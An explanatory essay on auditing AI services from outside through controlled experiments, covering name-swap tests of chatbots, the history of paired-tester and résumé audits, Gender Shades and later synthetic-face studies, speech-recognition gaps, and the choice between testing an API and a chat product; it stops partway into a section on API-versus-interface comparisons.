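# Auditing AI services from outside with controlled experiments

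## What an outside auditor can see, and where the method comes from

An audit of an AI service is a systematic check of its behavior against criteria the auditor set beforehand. Companies audit their own systems or hire firms to do it. In an outside audit, academics, journalists or campaign groups examine a service they did not help build, often with no more access than an ordinary customer has. An outside audit can be a controlled experiment, in which the auditor sends the service inputs that differ in one respect and compares the outputs.

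An outside auditor can test whether a chatbot gives worse advice when the user's name changes. Suppose Emily and Lakisha do the same job and both ask what salary to request in a pay negotiation. The auditor can type the question under each name, save the replies, and repeat this as many times as the budget allows. These inputs and outputs are the auditor's only evidence. The auditor does not have the training data, which is the text the model learned from, or the weights, which are the numbers the model uses to turn an input into an output. The auditor also cannot see the hidden instructions the company gives the model before each conversation, or the usage logs, which record what real people asked and what replies they got.

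An outside auditor's level of access is usually called black-box access, which means the auditor can send inputs to a system and see its outputs, but nothing more. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare it to how most people use ChatGPT or Google Search. They argue that every auditor should have at least this level of access, but acknowledge that it is not enough for every purpose.

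A study from inside a company gives some idea of what outside auditors could learn with the access they lack. ChatGPT can store a user's name and draw on it in later chats. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's own records to study the effect of names in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. They took the opening messages of real chats and had the company's models answer them again as if the user had a different name. They found no significant difference in accuracy or clarity between replies to male and female names. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of paired replies to randomly chosen English prompts, though the rate passed 2% when the older GPT-3.5 model wrote stories. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

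An outside auditor can repeat the name swap but can't draw a random sample of real traffic. Because of that sampling, the 0.1% figure applies to ChatGPT's users and not just to a list of prompts somebody wrote. Eloundou and colleagues say that privacy prevents anyone from directly reproducing their results, although others can reuse the method.

### Observing and experimenting

One way to study the salary question is to collect real conversations from many Emilys and many Lakishas and compare the advice they got. If the Lakishas got lower figures, the name might be the reason. But the two groups might also differ in trade, city or how they phrase their questions, and any of these could change the figure. A feature that is correlated with the one under study and also affects the output is called a confounder. Collections of real cases contain many confounders, including some that nobody thought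 to record.

In an experiment, the auditor writes the question and changes only the name, so if the answers differ by more than chance, the name caused the difference. But the experiment detects only the effects of what the auditor varied. If people called Lakisha tend to write differently from people called Emily, and the chatbot responds to the writing, a name swap will miss that effect. Eloundou and colleagues list this among the limits of their method.

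In AI, the word "audit" covers both approaches. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, complain that people now apply the word to almost any empirical study of an algorithm, whereas an audit study in the social sciences is by definition an experiment.

Four terms help in judging what a result is good for.

- *Internal validity* is how safely the auditor can credit a difference in outputs to the feature that varied. It is high if the two salary questions match except for the name, and lower if Lakisha's version also has a typing error in it.
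- *External validity* is how far a result holds for other inputs, users, settings or times. A gap in salary advice in March may not appear in medical advice, or in salary advice in June.
- *Ecological validity* is how closely the content, task and setting of a test match real use, and it is one ground for external validity. A prompt that demands a single dollar figure is further from real use than a rambling message typed into the app by someone whose name the chatbot has stored.
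- *Construct validity* is whether a score measures the thing it is named after. An auditor who counts words and calls the shorter reply "worse advice" has measured length.

### From paired testers to swapped names

The experimental audit is much older than AI, and it began because asking people whether they discriminate does not work. Employers and landlords fear lawsuits, want to look good, and may not know their own motives. Gaddis (2018), in *Audit Studies*, describes such survey questions as having low construct validity, because they measure what people will admit to rather than whether they discriminate. Pay and employment statistics have a different weakness. Employers see far more of an applicant than researchers do, so a gap between groups might reflect something missing from the data.

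Activists in the 1940s and 1950s got around both problems by sending people to apply and watching what happened. Gaddis identifies a study commissioned by the British government, which W. W. Daniel published in 1968, as the earliest known sizeable audit. Daniel's team doubted that interviews would be accurate or convince anyone who already held a strong view. So they had groups of three people, usually a white English person, a white immigrant and a Black person, apply for the same homes, jobs and services. The results helped bring about the Race Relations Act of 1968, which outlawed racial discrimination in housing and employment. In the United States, the Department of Housing and Urban Development ran 3,264 paired tests across 40 metropolitan areas in 1977.

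The National Research Council's *Experimental Methods for Assessing Discrimination* (2004) describes how a paired test works. Researchers pick two testers of different races, match them on income, education and whatever else matters in the market being tested, train them to behave alike and give them equivalent documents. The testers visit the same office in random order, and the difference in their treatment is the estimate of discrimination. In one study of Chicago car dealers, the dealers' opening offers to white men were about $1,000 above what the dealer had paid, and their opening offers to Black men were about $1,935 above.

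People are hard to match, though. Two testers differ in accent, height, manner and many other ways, and the economist James Heckman argued that these differences could produce the measured gap or hide a real one. Testers also usually know what the study is for, which may unintentionally affect how they act.

Sending written applications solves most of this problem. British researchers sent matched applications by post as early as 1969, for 128 advertised jobs. In the best-known study, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés in response to over 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They randomly assigned each résumé a distinctively white or distinctively Black name, so the quality of the résumés could not explain a gap in callbacks. Applicants with white names needed to send about 10 résumés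 to get one callback, and applicants with Black names about 15, so the white names received 50% more callbacks.

The design has limits that carry over to chatbots. It measures only callbacks, which Vecchione and colleagues call a "thin slice" of the hiring process, and leaves out interviews, offers and pay. A name may also suggest social class, not just race. Bertrand and Mullainathan looked for signs of this in the education of mothers who chose each name and found little, but the National Research Council did not think the check settled the question. The experiment shows beyond much doubt that names affect callbacks, but it takes further argument to show that the effect is due to race.

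### Carrying the audit over to platforms

By the 2010s, software determined which flats, jobs and news stories people saw. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed using audit studies to examine online platforms, and grouped the possible designs into five types.

| Design | What the researcher does | Does the researcher vary a chosen feature? |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Obtains the algorithm and reads it | No |
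| Noninvasive user audit | Asks users what the platform showed them, or collects it with their consent | No |
| Scraping audit | Sends repeated queries by script and records the results | No |
| Sock puppet audit | Runs programs that pose as users with chosen traits | Yes |
| Crowdsourced audit | Recruits people to act as testers | Yes |

Sandvig and colleagues expected little from the code audit, even where a company would allow it. After Reddit published part of its ranking code, expert programmers still disagreed publicly about what it did. Sandvig and colleagues also thought that surveys of users and plain scraping would struggle to establish causes, because the researcher doesn't assign users to different conditions. They liked the sock puppet audit as a scientific method but worried that American computer-misuse law made it risky, so they favoured paying people to do what the sock puppets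 would have done.

A name-swap test of a chatbot is closest to the sock puppet audit. Many such tests, however, go through the API, the programming interface that developers use to query a model automatically. Sandvig and colleagues classified API queries as scraping because a researcher who uses an API is not acting like a user. A typical chatbot audit therefore combines the experimental logic of a sock puppet audit with the access method of a scraping audit. It can identify causes very well while testing something that ordinary users never use.

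They also saw that the target had changed. A housing audit samples many landlords to estimate how common discrimination is, and no single landlord matters much, whereas an audit of Google examines one company. Sandvig and colleagues thought such an audit would look more like investigative reporting than a survey, and that the company would fight back.

The aim has since widened beyond discrimination. In *AI Auditing*, a set of university course slides, Head and Metaxa describe the newer goal as inferring how black-box systems work without inside access. They trace this goal to *Auditing Algorithms* by Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021), a successor to the 2014 paper with the same main title.

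### When the subject is a model

Bertrand and Mullainathan could not send an employer the same résumé twice with only the name changed, because the employer would have noticed. Instead, they sent different résumés of similar quality and let the differences average out over many job advertisements. A chatbot has no record of earlier attempts if its memory is off and each attempt starts a new conversation. An auditor can therefore ask it the same question thousands of times with one word changed. This is as close as anyone can get to seeing what would have happened to the same applicant under another name.

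Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, show how large an outside audit can be. They wrote 42 prompts asking for advice about a named person, such as what to offer for that person's bicycle or what starting salary to propose. They ran each prompt with 40 names, 100 times per name, for a total of 168,000 answers. GPT-4 gave the least favourable figures for names associated with Black women. When the prompt supplied a relevant number, such as the bicycle's estimated value, the gaps mostly vanished. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the findings are historical, but the same design can still produce tests of this size. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors*, argue more generally that an algorithm has to be far more specific than a human decision usually is, which gives investigators more ways to probe it.

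The model's output is also random, so the same prompt may get different answers. Eloundou and colleagues describe a request for five projects in "ECE", an abbreviation that ChatGPT sometimes interpreted as education and sometimes as engineering, in proportions that shifted with the user's name. When they changed "5" to "some", the difference between the names disappeared. Someone who tried the original prompt once as Emily and once as Lakisha could have seen a striking difference, but one pair of answers can't show whether the name or chance caused it.

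Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave 17 models, in 24 configurations, written cases of patients in pain and changed only the patient's race and sex, either stated or implied by a name. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found no statistically significant difference in any of the 1,386 they made. They describe the opioid result as a failure to detect a difference, not as proof that none exists. The share of answers that gave the same white male patient the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the model and its settings. They also compared every gap between groups with how often the model changed its answer to an identical prompt. Human employers are surely inconsistent too, but a résumé study can't rerun an employer to measure how inconsistent. An auditor can measure this noise in a model, so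 an audit should account for it.

Young and Matthews point out that most audits of medical AI go through an "unversioned endpoint", an address where the company can swap in a different model without changing the label. Such an audit describes the service as it was during the weeks when the auditor collected the results. If someone repeats the test later and gets a different answer, the auditor may have been wrong or the service may have changed, and black-box access alone may not be enough to tell which.

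The owner can also change the service because of the audit. Sandvig and colleagues recount that Google stopped placing its own health pages first in search results after the practice drew publicity. Head and Metaxa mention makers of face-analysis software who improved their products after auditors contacted them, while companies that nobody contacted did not. Such corrections are the best argument for doing audits, since a study of 1,300 employers could not correct them all at once. Because the owner can change the service, a finding can also stop being true soon after publication, and a company in a hurry might fix little beyond the service's responses to the prompts in the paper.

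### What control costs

For decades, social scientists have had to trade realism against precision when designing experiments. The National Research Council rates laboratory experiments highest for internal validity but warns that their results may not apply to other people and places. Field experiments are more realistic, but they "inevitably sacrifice some methodological precision".

Every choice in a chatbot audit involves the same tradeoff. The more the auditor holds fixed, the clearer the cause of a difference in the answers, but the less the test may resemble real use. Salinas and colleagues asked for a number because numbers are easy to compare, but few people want only a number from a conversation about their career. Letting users write their own messages would make the test more realistic, but Emily and Lakisha would then ask different things, and those differences could also explain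 why their answers differed.

Inside access does not solve this problem. Eloundou and colleagues had real users' messages but replayed only the first message of each chat. Once the chatbot's first reply changes, the user might have written something else next, and the rest of the recorded conversation no longer fits. An outside auditor who also has to invent the messages is even further from real use. Such an auditor may be able to prove that changing a name changes the salary advice without knowing how many people have received the worse advice.

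## Choosing between controlled inputs and real-world samples

An auditor must first decide what to send to the service. They can write or generate controlled inputs, in which only chosen features vary, or collect a real-world sample, such as photographs from websites or recordings of interviews. The two kinds of input measure different things and can lead to opposite conclusions about the same service.

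### The effect and the gap

Let *f*(*x*) be the result a service gives for an input *x*. It could be a dollar figure, or 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. If the answers vary from one try to the next, *f*(*x*) is the average over many tries. To measure what a feature does, the auditor makes two versions of each input, one with the feature and one without it, and averages the differences:

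effect = average of [ *f*(*x* with the feature) − *f*(*x* without the feature) ], other features fixed

In a real-world sample, each input comes in only one version. The auditor can only split the sample into two groups and compare them:

gap = (average of *f* among inputs with the feature) − (average of *f* among inputs without it)

The effect of a feature is how much the output changes when only that feature of an input is changed. The gap is the difference in output between inputs with the feature and inputs without it, which may differ in other ways too. If researchers assign the feature at random, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with the names on their résumés, the gap is a good estimate of the effect. Skin tones in a collection of photographs aren't randomly assigned, so the gap may partly reflect other differences between the photographs.

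In an invented example, a classifier guesses from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. It misclassifies 20% of short-haired women and 4% of long-haired women, whatever their skin tone. An auditor collects photographs in which 75% of the darker-skinned women and 25% of the lighter-skinned women have short hair.

| Group | Short-haired (20% errors) | Long-haired (4% errors) | Error rate for the group |
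|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 75% | 25% | 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 4% = 16% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 25% | 75% | 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 4% = 8% |

The error rate is 8 percentage points higher for the darker-skinned group than for the lighter-skinned group, but the whole gap comes from hair. Short hair adds 16 points to the error rate, and the share of women with short hair is 50 points higher in the darker-skinned group, so hair accounts for 0.5 × 16 = 8 points. If the auditor could change only the skin tone in every photograph, the error rates would stay the same, so the effect of skin tone is zero.

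A different set of photographs would produce a different gap from the same classifier. If half the women in each group had short hair, both error rates would be 12%. A sample can also hide a real effect. Suppose the classifier's error rate were 8 percentage points higher for darker-skinned women at both hair lengths, but only 25% of them had short hair, compared with 75% of the lighter-skinned women. Both groups would have an error rate of 16%, and the auditor would see no gap.

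An auditor who has recorded hair length can keep it from confounding the results by comparing women only with others of the same hair length. This works only for recorded confounders, and only if the sample has enough people with each combination of features. With controlled inputs, the auditor doesn't need a list of confounders, because everything the auditor doesn't change is the same in both versions of an input, including features nobody has noticed. The auditor can also make as many images of short-haired, lighter-skinned women as the test requires instead of finding them.

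Even in a controlled experiment, the measured effect is an average over the inputs the auditor chose, so it may not hold for other inputs. If skin tone affects a service's output only in dim photographs, an auditor who tests only bright ones will miss the effect.

The classifier misclassifies 16% of the darker-skinned women in the example and 8% of the lighter-skinned women. If a building used it to decide who may enter the women's changing room, darker-skinned women would be turned away twice as often, and explaining that their hair caused the errors would do little to answer their complaint. American discrimination law makes a similar distinction between disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of their group, and disparate impact, which is applying the same rule to everyone with worse results for one group.

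Speech recognition errors also harm people before anyone has identified the cause. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, studied African Americans whose voice assistants and dictation software misrecognized their speech, and found that the failures made them feel othered. They would presumably feel the same whether the cause was their accent, their choice of words or a bad microphone.

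An auditor can use the gap to see who bears the errors in a particular population, and an engineer can use the effect to see what the software is reacting to. Reporting one as the other will mislead people, and the best-known audit of a commercial AI service shows how easily readers can confuse the two on their own.

### Gender Shades

In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ each sold developers a service that guessed gender from a photograph. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that two existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, 79.6% in one and 86.2% in the other. Buolamwini and Gebru built a new test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and their populations mostly had skin tones near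 the light or dark end of the range. A dermatologist assigned each person's definitive skin type on a six-point scale.

| Service | Errors on darker-skinned women | Errors on darker-skinned men | Errors on lighter-skinned women | Errors on lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

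Overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%, so a company quoting only that figure could have called its product ready for everyone.

Buolamwini and Gebru balanced their photographs by gender and skin type, but they couldn't balance everything else. They did check one confounder, photo quality. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have produced the gap, so they looked at South Africa alone, where the photographs were consistent and 91 of the 437 members had lighter skin. All of Microsoft's mistakes there were on darker-skinned women. That makes photo quality an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out hair, makeup or face shape. Buolamwini and Gebru wrote that darker skin alone might not be responsible, and that it might go together with facial shapes or "gender display norms" that were rare in the companies' training data. Many people who have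 since cited the study leave out this caveat.

All three companies released new versions within months. When auditors repeated the test in August 2018, the error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Ece Kamar, a senior researcher at Microsoft, described the improvement on the company's blog as mainly a technical challenge and recommended collecting more varied data and measuring performance carefully. Following this advice did not require knowing exactly what the classifiers were reacting to, because a company that adds many photographs of darker-skinned women to its training data also adds many short-haired women and many kinds of faces.

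The repeat audit added Amazon's service, Rekognition, which misclassified 31.4% of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. Amazon objected strongly. In *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, made several complaints, some much better than others.

Wood's best point was that guessing gender is a different feature from facial recognition, which police forces use to match a face to a particular person. High error rates on gender don't prove that the police will arrest the wrong woman. This issue of construct validity limits what anyone should conclude from the audit, but it doesn't change the error rates the auditors measured.

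Wood also said that results depend on the confidence threshold. The service attaches a confidence score to each answer, and a customer can ignore answers below a chosen level. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women in its own version of the test, while the repeat audit found 16.97%, because IBM had counted only answers with more than 99% confidence. Both numbers can be right, but IBM's leaves out the faces that its software classified with less confidence, and a customer who accepts every answer will get an error rate closer to the auditors' figure. Amazon recommended a 99% threshold for police identifying people, not for guessing gender.

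Wood added that Amazon had improved the service in November, after the audit, and had found no significant difference in accuracy when it tested more than 12,000 photographs of men and women from six ethnic groups. Wood didn't say where those photographs came from, and the test grouped people by ethnicity rather than skin type. The photographs were also another real-world sample, with its own mix of hair, lighting and age, so the test might reveal a gap but couldn't show what caused the one in the parliamentary portraits.

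### Changing one thing about a face

Two teams of company researchers tried to settle that with experiments. The earlier team, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues at IBM (2018), first confirmed in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* that the problem still existed. On a close copy of the *Gender Shades* photographs, IBM's live service in August 2018 correctly classified the gender of 82.5% of darker-skinned women and at least 98.5% of every other group.

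The researchers then edited the photographs to change people's apparent skin tone. Skin tones in these portraits differed almost entirely in brightness, so they did this by changing the brightness, using both a quick, crude method and a slow one that looked more realistic. Most of the service's scores barely changed. With the realistic edits, 76.6% of the darker-skinned women's scores changed by 0.1 or less on a scale from 0 (female) to 1 (male). Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin tone by itself had a minimal effect, which is fair for the group as a whole. But by their count the service had misclassified only 33 of these 212 women before the edits. Lightening their skin with the realistic method corrected 9 of those mistakes, or about a quarter, and the crude method corrected 5.

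Hair length seemed a more likely cause, since 29 of the 33 had short hair. But unlike in the invented example, a skin-type gap remained at each hair length. The real service recognized 75% of short-haired darker-skinned women and 90% of short-haired lighter-skinned women. For long-haired women, the figures were 92% and 99.5%. Muthukumar and colleagues had no convincing way to restyle someone's hair in a photograph, so they cropped it out and tested other classifiers on the face alone. These still did worse on darker-skinned women. The researchers concluded that hair wasn't the cause either and suspected differences in lips, eyes and cheeks.

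In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) varied hair too, by generating the whole face with StyleGAN2, an image generator that turns a long list of numbers into a realistic portrait. Small changes in the numbers change the face gradually, so researchers can look for a way to adjust them that, say, lengthens the hair and changes little else.

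To find these directions, the team generated 5,000 random faces and paid crowd workers to rate each one for gender, skin tone, hair length, age, facial hair, makeup, smiling and how fake it looked. They fitted a simple statistical model that linked the numbers to the ratings. The directions overlapped at first, so shortening the hair also made the faces look more masculine. The team corrected this by removing from each direction the part it shared with the others. They then took 1,000 starting faces and made a set of eight versions of each, called a transect, covering every combination of pale or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance.

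To check the generator's output, the team had five workers rate each feature of every new image and treated the workers' perception as the correct answer. An image meant to show a woman counted as a man if the workers saw a man. The team removed faces that looked fake or ambiguous, and later children and teenagers, which left 5,335 of the 8,000 images. Collecting the roughly half a million ratings took about ten hours.

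The team then tested two classifiers they had trained on public collections of photographs. They avoided commercial services because a company might change its product unpredictably, and then nobody could repeat the test. Their paper therefore demonstrates a method but provides no direct evidence about the services Buolamwini and Gebru had tested.

On a copy of the parliamentary portraits, both classifiers did much worse on darker-skinned women, just as the commercial ones had. On the matched faces, both still made more mistakes on women than on men, and more on short-haired women than on long-haired women, but changing only skin tone made no consistent difference. A regression that included all the rated features attributed errors to facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age, and almost none to skin tone. Balakrishnan and colleagues would add short-haired women and long-haired men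 of every race, and more children, to the training data, whereas someone working from the portraits might add more darker-skinned women.

This striking result is easy to overstate. The team varied skin tone while keeping the rest of the face as constant as they could. Both Muthukumar's team and Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that classifiers were trained on too few African women's faces. If that is the problem, darkening the skin of an otherwise unchanged face will not reveal it, so the software could still work badly for Black women even if skin tone itself has little effect.

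The two teams also disagree about the role of hair, possibly only because they tested different classifiers. But Muthukumar and colleagues' cropping test shows only that a classifier can have a gap without using hair, not whether a classifier given images that include hair relies on it. The measurement of hair length is also unreliable. Muthukumar and colleagues judged 46% of the lighter-skinned women in their copy of the portraits to be short-haired, while Balakrishnan and colleagues found almost none in theirs.

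Every member of Balakrishnan's team listed Amazon Web Services as an affiliation, which is a possible conflict of interest because Amazon had been contesting *Gender Shades* the year before. However, the method is public enough for others to check, and it has since produced results that would be unwelcome to any vendor.

### Finding gaps as well as explaining them away

Amazon had complained that auditors were testing gender guessing when they should have been testing facial recognition. In *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) ran a controlled test of facial recognition, but on three public research models rather than Amazon's product. They started with 100 generated faces and made six versions of each, one male and one female for each of three races (white, Black and East Asian). They then varied the pose, lighting, age and expression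 of each version, which gave 10,200 images, and combined these into 48,000 pairs. The models had to decide whether each pair showed the same person.

The faces were synthetic, so there was no record of whether two images showed the same person. Nine people judged each pair, and the researchers dropped the two highest and two lowest scores and averaged the other five. A model could make two kinds of mistake: matching faces that people judged to be different, or failing to match faces that people judged to be the same. All three models made more mistakes on Black and East Asian faces than on white faces, and one did especially badly on Black women when the pose changed.

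The generator may draw Black faces that look more alike, which would make them harder to tell apart. Liang and colleagues had some protection against this because their human judges found the pairs about equally similar, or equally different, in every group. But the judges may have shared a bias, since people are worse at telling apart faces from groups other than their own, and the researchers couldn't ensure that the judges came from different parts of the world.

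Apart from the change of task, the way the faces were altered may explain why this result differs from the one from 2020. Liang and colleagues moved the faces in the direction that the generator had learned to associate with a racial label. This changed more than skin tone, so it could reveal effects that a change of skin tone alone would miss. It also makes the result harder to interpret, because nobody can tell which part of the change caused the harm.

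*Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) reused these faces, under the name CausalFace, to study CLIP, a widely used open model that scores how well a caption fits a picture. It measured how strongly CLIP associated each face with phrases such as "a photo of a friendly person". Smiling changed the scores more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age. Black women's faces got extreme scores, with the lowest association with competence of any group when frowning and the highest when smiling broadly.

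Hausladen and colleagues then repeated part of the analysis on two large collections of real photographs. The differences between groups became less distinct, and the distinctive pattern in how CLIP scored Black women of different ages disappeared. They think the controlled faces revealed a bias that differences in expression, pose and lighting had hidden. That may well be right, and it would be the reverse of what happened in 2020, when controlling the inputs made a gap disappear. But 100 starting faces also contain much less human variety than tens of thousands of photographs of real people, which may partly explain the clearer differences.

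### Artefacts

A synthetic face may contain features that the experimenter didn't intend. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that their generator sometimes gave a man a beard when they lengthened his hair, which could explain why longer hair didn't seem to make men harder to classify. It also tended to add earrings when they turned a darker-skinned man into a darker-skinned woman. Earrings are a strong cue to gender, so a classifier that used them would do unusually well on darker-skinned women, the group for which the portraits had shown the most errors. The team noticed this only after collecting the ratings, so their analysis couldn't correct for it, which weakens their finding about skin tone.

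An auditor can check for artefacts and limit their effects in several ways. People can rate the images, as they did for both synthetic-face teams, and the auditor can then discard those that look fake and adjust for unwanted changes that the ratings reveal. Hausladen and colleagues also found that six statistical measures of CLIP's behavior were similar on the synthetic faces and on real photographs. Muthukumar and colleagues avoided some of the problem by editing photographs of real people, and checked whether two editing methods with different weaknesses gave results that agreed.

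These checks help with artefacts that people can see. A classifier may also react to tiny pixel patterns that no human rater would notice, and nobody has a complete list of those. Real-world samples also have hidden features, in the form of confounders, and the auditor can't regenerate the world without them. Controlled inputs can be regenerated, so once Balakrishnan and colleagues knew about the earrings, they could say how to fix the next version.

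Editing text can also introduce artefacts. If an auditor changes "he" to "she" throughout a patient's message that mentions a prostate, the two versions differ in more than gender, because the edited one describes something very unusual. A different answer from the chatbot may therefore be reasonable.

### Can anyone change only a person's race?

Some critics think the formula for the effect doesn't work when the feature is race or gender. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued this in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), and made a related argument about gender with the philosopher Lily Hu in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020).

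An experimenter who flips someone's race while fixing everything else has to treat race as a trait inside a person, like a blood type, that causes other things. In Kohler-Hausmann's view, race is a position in a society, and many of its supposed effects, such as how others treat a person and what they expect, are part of what it means to have that race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say the same of sex. If an experimenter strips all of this away, only a skin shade or some letters in a name remain, and those matter morally only because of the social meanings the experimenter tried to remove.

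I think the example of makeup shows the force of this better than any abstract statement could.

Balakrishnan and colleagues entered gender, makeup and facial hair into their regression as separate features, so their figure for gender is the effect of looking like a woman apart from any makeup or the lack of a beard. It isn't clear what that effect is, or why it should matter more than the overall effect of looking like a woman, with those features included. They also say the method requires leaving out anything that the feature under study influences, and whether gender influences makeup depends on what one thinks gender is.

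Auditors usually reply by making a narrower claim. A photo classifier receives pixels, not a person's race, and a chatbot receives words. An auditor can change a name from Emily to Lakisha and report that changing the name changed the advice, without any theory of race. Balakrishnan and colleagues took this approach, using "gender" to mean what a casual observer would report seeing. Buolamwini and Gebru had also used skin type instead of racial labels, partly because racial categories differ between countries and change over time.

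That reply justifies the experiment, but as with the résumés, the auditor needs further argument to get from an effect of the name to an effect of race, and must then show that the difference in advice is unfair. The critics are also right that someone must decide what to hold fixed. A name swap misses any reaction to how people write, such as worse advice for users who write in African American English. Calling the dialect a confounder treats it as separate from race, and many of the people who get the worse advice would disagree. The auditor can address this by varying the dialect as well, alone and together with the name, and reporting the effect of each change. A null result for one cue should never be taken to show that the service treats the whole group fairly.

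### What can happen

A controlled experiment can be informative even if its inputs would never occur in practice, such as eight job applicants who are computer-generated variants of one another. The psychologist Douglas Mook defended artificial experiments in his 1983 paper *In Defense of External Invalidity*. Critics often dismissed laboratory studies because the setting was unnatural or the participants were unrepresentative. Mook replied that many of these studies were never meant to estimate anything about the outside world. Researchers often use an experiment to test a prediction about what should happen in the laboratory, and an artificial finding can be interesting because it shows "what can occur, even if it rarely does".

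Auditors often test a company's claim about its own system, such as that its chatbot ignores users' names when it gives salary advice. If an auditor changes only the name and the advice reliably changes, the claim is false, however odd the prompt. The auditor doesn't need a representative sample of prompts, because one counterexample is enough to refute the claim. Résumé tests of language models can work the same way.

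Mook's argument doesn't cover claims about real users, which most auditors want to make. An auditor who writes that a chatbot "underpays women" needs prompts that resemble what women actually ask. The argument also works much better for positive results than for negative ones. A failure on an artificial prompt proves that the failure is possible, but a hundred artificial prompts without a failure do little to rule out failures on other prompts. Nor does the argument help auditors estimate how often failures occur in use.

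### Using both

An auditor who has the resources should use both kinds of input, and a 2020 study of speech recognition is a good model. Allison Koenecke, then a doctoral candidate at Stanford, and colleagues tested services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. According to Stanford News' *Stanford researchers find that automated speech recognition is more likely to misinterpret black speakers*, they used more than 2,000 samples from recorded interviews with Black and white Americans. The Black speakers came from Washington, DC, Rochester in New York and a town in North Carolina, and the white speakers came from California. The researchers matched the samples on age and gender.

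Word error rate counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words the person said. The average across the five services was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, but these figures don't show what caused the difference. The Black speakers used African American Vernacular English to varying degrees, and the additional errors might have come from its grammar and vocabulary, its pronunciation, or both.

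To separate these explanations, Koenecke and colleagues compared identical phrases spoken by Black and white speakers. Differences in grammar and vocabulary could not explain a gap on these phrases, yet it was just as large. They concluded that the problem was in the acoustic models, the parts of the software that turn sound into likely words. A company trying to close the gap would therefore probably gain more from training the software on more recordings of African American English than on more text.

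Comparing identical phrases is not a full experiment, because different people said them, in interviews that different teams recorded in different places. Microphones and regional accents could still account for some of the gap. A stricter test would have the same speaker say the same phrase in two accents in the same room, but the performance may not sound like anyone's real speech. The researchers still learned a lot by starting with real recordings, finding a gap that affects real people, and then holding one likely cause fixed.

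Real recordings also have the advantage of containing problems that an auditor wouldn't think to put in an experiment. *Decoding disparities* (2024) compared several speech recognition systems on conversations between nurses and Black and white patients at home. Amazon's general-purpose system had a word error rate of 86% on remarks of fewer than five words and 37% on remarks of more than eleven. Often it transcribed the words correctly but assigned them to the wrong person, because people were talking quickly or over each other. An auditor who hired actors to read complete sentences one at a time would have had no reason to vary the length of the remarks, and would have missed that the system could record a patient's "no" as the nurse's.

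## Choosing which version of the service to test

An auditor with a set of inputs still has to decide where to send them. The salary question could go to the ChatGPT app, to OpenAI's API, or to an imitation of the app that the auditor has built, and a model with the same name may give different advice in each.

### What comes between the model and the user

In a chat product, a message passes through several layers on its way to the model and back. The company's software checks the account and may route the message to one of several models. It adds hidden instructions, usually called the system prompt, and perhaps the user's saved preferences and memories from earlier chats. The model may run a web search before it answers. Filters may then block or change the answer, and the website formats the result. A developer who uses the API writes the instructions or leaves them out, chooses many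 of the settings, and gets web search only on request.

Some of these layers exist only in the chat product. In 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT might move sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to a different model. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found no indication that this happens to GPT-4o queries sent through the API.

The API is the easiest version to test because a script can send thousands of questions with the same settings every time. The results apply to the model with those settings, and so to products that other companies build on it in the same way. They are only indirect evidence about the app.

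Testing the chat product shows what ordinary users see, but it is slow. Someone has to paste in every question or write a script that operates the website, which the company's terms may forbid. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, limited their script to 150 queries every three hours to avoid burdening the companies. At that pace, the 168,000 answers that Salinas and colleagues collected for their name-swap study would take 140 days. A new account with its memory off also differs from the account of a long-time user, so some auditors test through real users' accounts.

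An auditor can also build a copy of the product by finding its hidden instructions and giving them to the same model through the API. A copy is as fast to test as the API, but the results apply to the product only if the two behave alike.

### One set of questions, two routes

Wang and colleagues measured how much the choice between the API and the chat product matters. They tested seven systems: two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash at two settings. Between March and May 2026, they gave each system questions from nine benchmarks, which are standard tests with an agreed way of scoring. They sent identical prompts through both the API and the chat product, five times each.

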